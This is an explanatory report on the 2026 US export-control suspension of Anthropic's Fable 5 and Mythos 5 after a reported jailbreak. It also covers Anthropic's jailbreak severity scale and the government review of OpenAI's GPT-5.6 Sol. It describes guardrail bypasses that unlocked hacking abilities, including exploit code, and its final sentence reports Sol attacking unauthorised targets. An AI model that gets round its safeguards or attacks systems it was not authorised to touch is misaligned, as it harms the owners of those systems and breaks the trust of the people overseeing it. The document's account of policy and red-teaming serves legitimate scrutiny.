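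Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Anthropic kept the models running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide that night.

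After two weeks of talks, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

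The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends on who uses the model, as supporters of regulating uses argue. The government could approve each organisation that used Mythos 5, but not each of the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on 13 June, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. The government then "reluctantly"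 imposed the controls, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough, and that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). One official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

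In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and concluded that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

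Both sides may be right about whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic did not take the models down when officials asked, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes. A short voluntary pause would have harmed Anthropic less than the order did, and it would have been a reasonable request if officials had shown evidence of a serious danger. Without details, Anthropic could not tell whether there was an emergency or the officials were mistaken.

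The public evidence about the flaw favours Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on an international export-control agreement, read the research and saw only the routine work of finding, fixing and testing flaws. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her and gave her a copy of the research, but officials do not seem to have answered her with technical details. More than 100 security experts and executives also asked the government to lift the order. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) quotes them as writing that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, although Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model.

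Some critics suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The company was already in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks denied any connection. The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the officials had not mentioned this when discussing the jailbreak. The government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much each concern influenced its decision.

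### What the other models could do

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

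This is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. In terms of marginal risk, withdrawing Fable 5 because of those results would achieve little while the other models stayed on sale. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the bypass, because the researchers used software with known flaws. Such a test can't show whether the bypass would also have made Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can. To find out, testers would have had to try the bypass on software with undiscovered flaws, with plenty of computing power, and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

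Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement didn't include a figure for how many more. The number could be large because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. For example, if Fable 5 received 10 million coding requests a day and 1,000 of them used the technique, the classifier would stop about 990 of those. If it also blocked one in 1,000 of the harmless requests, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks, or roughly ten for each attempt it stopped.

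When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, so the classifier may do little more than change which model looks for them. The classifier would be more useful if the technique in the report also worked on harder targets.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department acted. They may still have thought those safeguards too weak for a model this capable, but CAISI's reasoning is not public.

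### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and uses it to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something inside the safety margin, which is very unlikely to hurt anyone.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
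- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

Hardly any model could stay on the market under a rule against all jailbreaks. In April 2026 the UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's documentation that the AISI had also found a jailbreak for that model within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The US government left GPT-5.5 on sale. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that a jailbreak of Fable 5 is serious only if it unlocks something the other models cannot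 do, and the public evidence does not show that Amazon's jailbreak did.

Anthropic outlined a severity score for jailbreaks on 30 June and published a fuller draft in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor rates a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the ratings to place it on a scale from 0 to 4. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. The table shows how the criteria apply to the two accounts of Amazon's jailbreak.

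| Criterion | What raises the score | On Anthropic's evidence | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | Zero | High, because it opened up the abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | Low | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need little effort or skill with AI models | Fairly low, because the researchers needed several manual steps | Unclear |
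| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low, if Amazon kept it confidential | Higher, if five other companies also found a workaround |

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the draft rates it level 0, "Informational", and scoring stops. Anthropic's evidence puts the jailbreak at that level, while the administration's account would put it near the top of the scale. The score could not have settled the dispute, because it depends on the capability gain, which the two sides disagreed about. But scoring the jailbreak would at least have shown them that a test of the capability gain was missing.

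Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. This baseline also moves, so a jailbreak becomes less "severe" whenever a rival releases a more capable model. The rule also supports Anthropic's side of the dispute. However, the draft lets assessors raise the calculated level, for example when a jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw or nobody can block it soon, but never lower it.

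A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed four slightly different criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works in one answer or throughout a long task, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The more important difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do the scoring, by reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it on models from across the industry. Anthropic did that comparison itself while its own product was off the market.

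The framework came too late to influence the order, and Anthropic does not appear to have finished it, since its website still called it an "early draft" in late November 2026. Neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have published a score for Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. It offers no payment but lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The programme covers only hacking, so researchers cannot use it to report a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

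### An "unacceptable risk"

The order relied on two provisions of export law, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

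The second rule has little to do with whether a model is safe for the public. It covers uses that the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as work such as developing, operating or repairing controlled military items in support of a military intelligence service. It does not specify a probability, an amount of harm or a level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The order was also poorly matched to the danger, because it barred a Canadian employee of an American company from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. It became a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

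Export controls may not cover access to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers to their prompts but never the model's weights or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the law already covered it. The government could reply that foreign companies can train copies of a model on its answers, or that some answers are controlled technical information. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the argument about access a considerable stretch.

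The rule on military intelligence also does not specify what evidence officials need. Lutnick's letter named the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, but Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments did not have to approve the letter, although they review ordinary licence applications. If CAISI tested the jailbreak before the letter went out, it had less than a day to do so after Amazon's call.

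On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. A licensing statute would normally settle most of these matters before anyone used the power it grants.

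Once the letter arrived, the burden of proof was in practice on Anthropic, because officials review licence applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation instead. It added the new filter and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may well be useful, but no published rule specified what Anthropic had to do to get its models back.

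Anthropic also had no ordinary way to challenge the order in court, because Congress exempted these export-control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that usually let judges review agency decisions, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. A court can probably still decide whether an agency has exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June partly on that ground and claimed "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

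People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI criticized the order. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks limits on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified, called for a law with clear and consistent standards. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argued that the administration had imposed the mandatory approval that its own executive order had ruled out ten days earlier. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, saw "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by statute. In August, Maldonado (2026) was still asking Congress to create such a process, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*.

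### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next flagship model reached the public after a government review but without an export-control order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick were involved in the approval. The public got access on 9 July, Quartz (2026) reports.

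Officials were concerned about Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and the review does not appear to have started with a jailbreak. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. Sol remained below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a gradual release.

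This process was much better than the one Anthropic went through. Officials examined Sol before the public had come to depend on it, and raised specific concerns that OpenAI could address. A delay of 13 days is less disruptive than a sudden shutdown. But the government again published no standard, so outsiders do not know what results would have cleared Sol for release or stopped it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also confirmed that the company was discussing a possible government ownership stake, which would give the government a financial interest in a company whose models it approves.

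The Fable order made it harder for companies to refuse such a review. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. OpenAI cooperated, but wrote that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

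The review almost certainly missed Sol's tendency to attack unauthorised targets, because OpenAI did not test for it until after the attack on Hugging Face in July.
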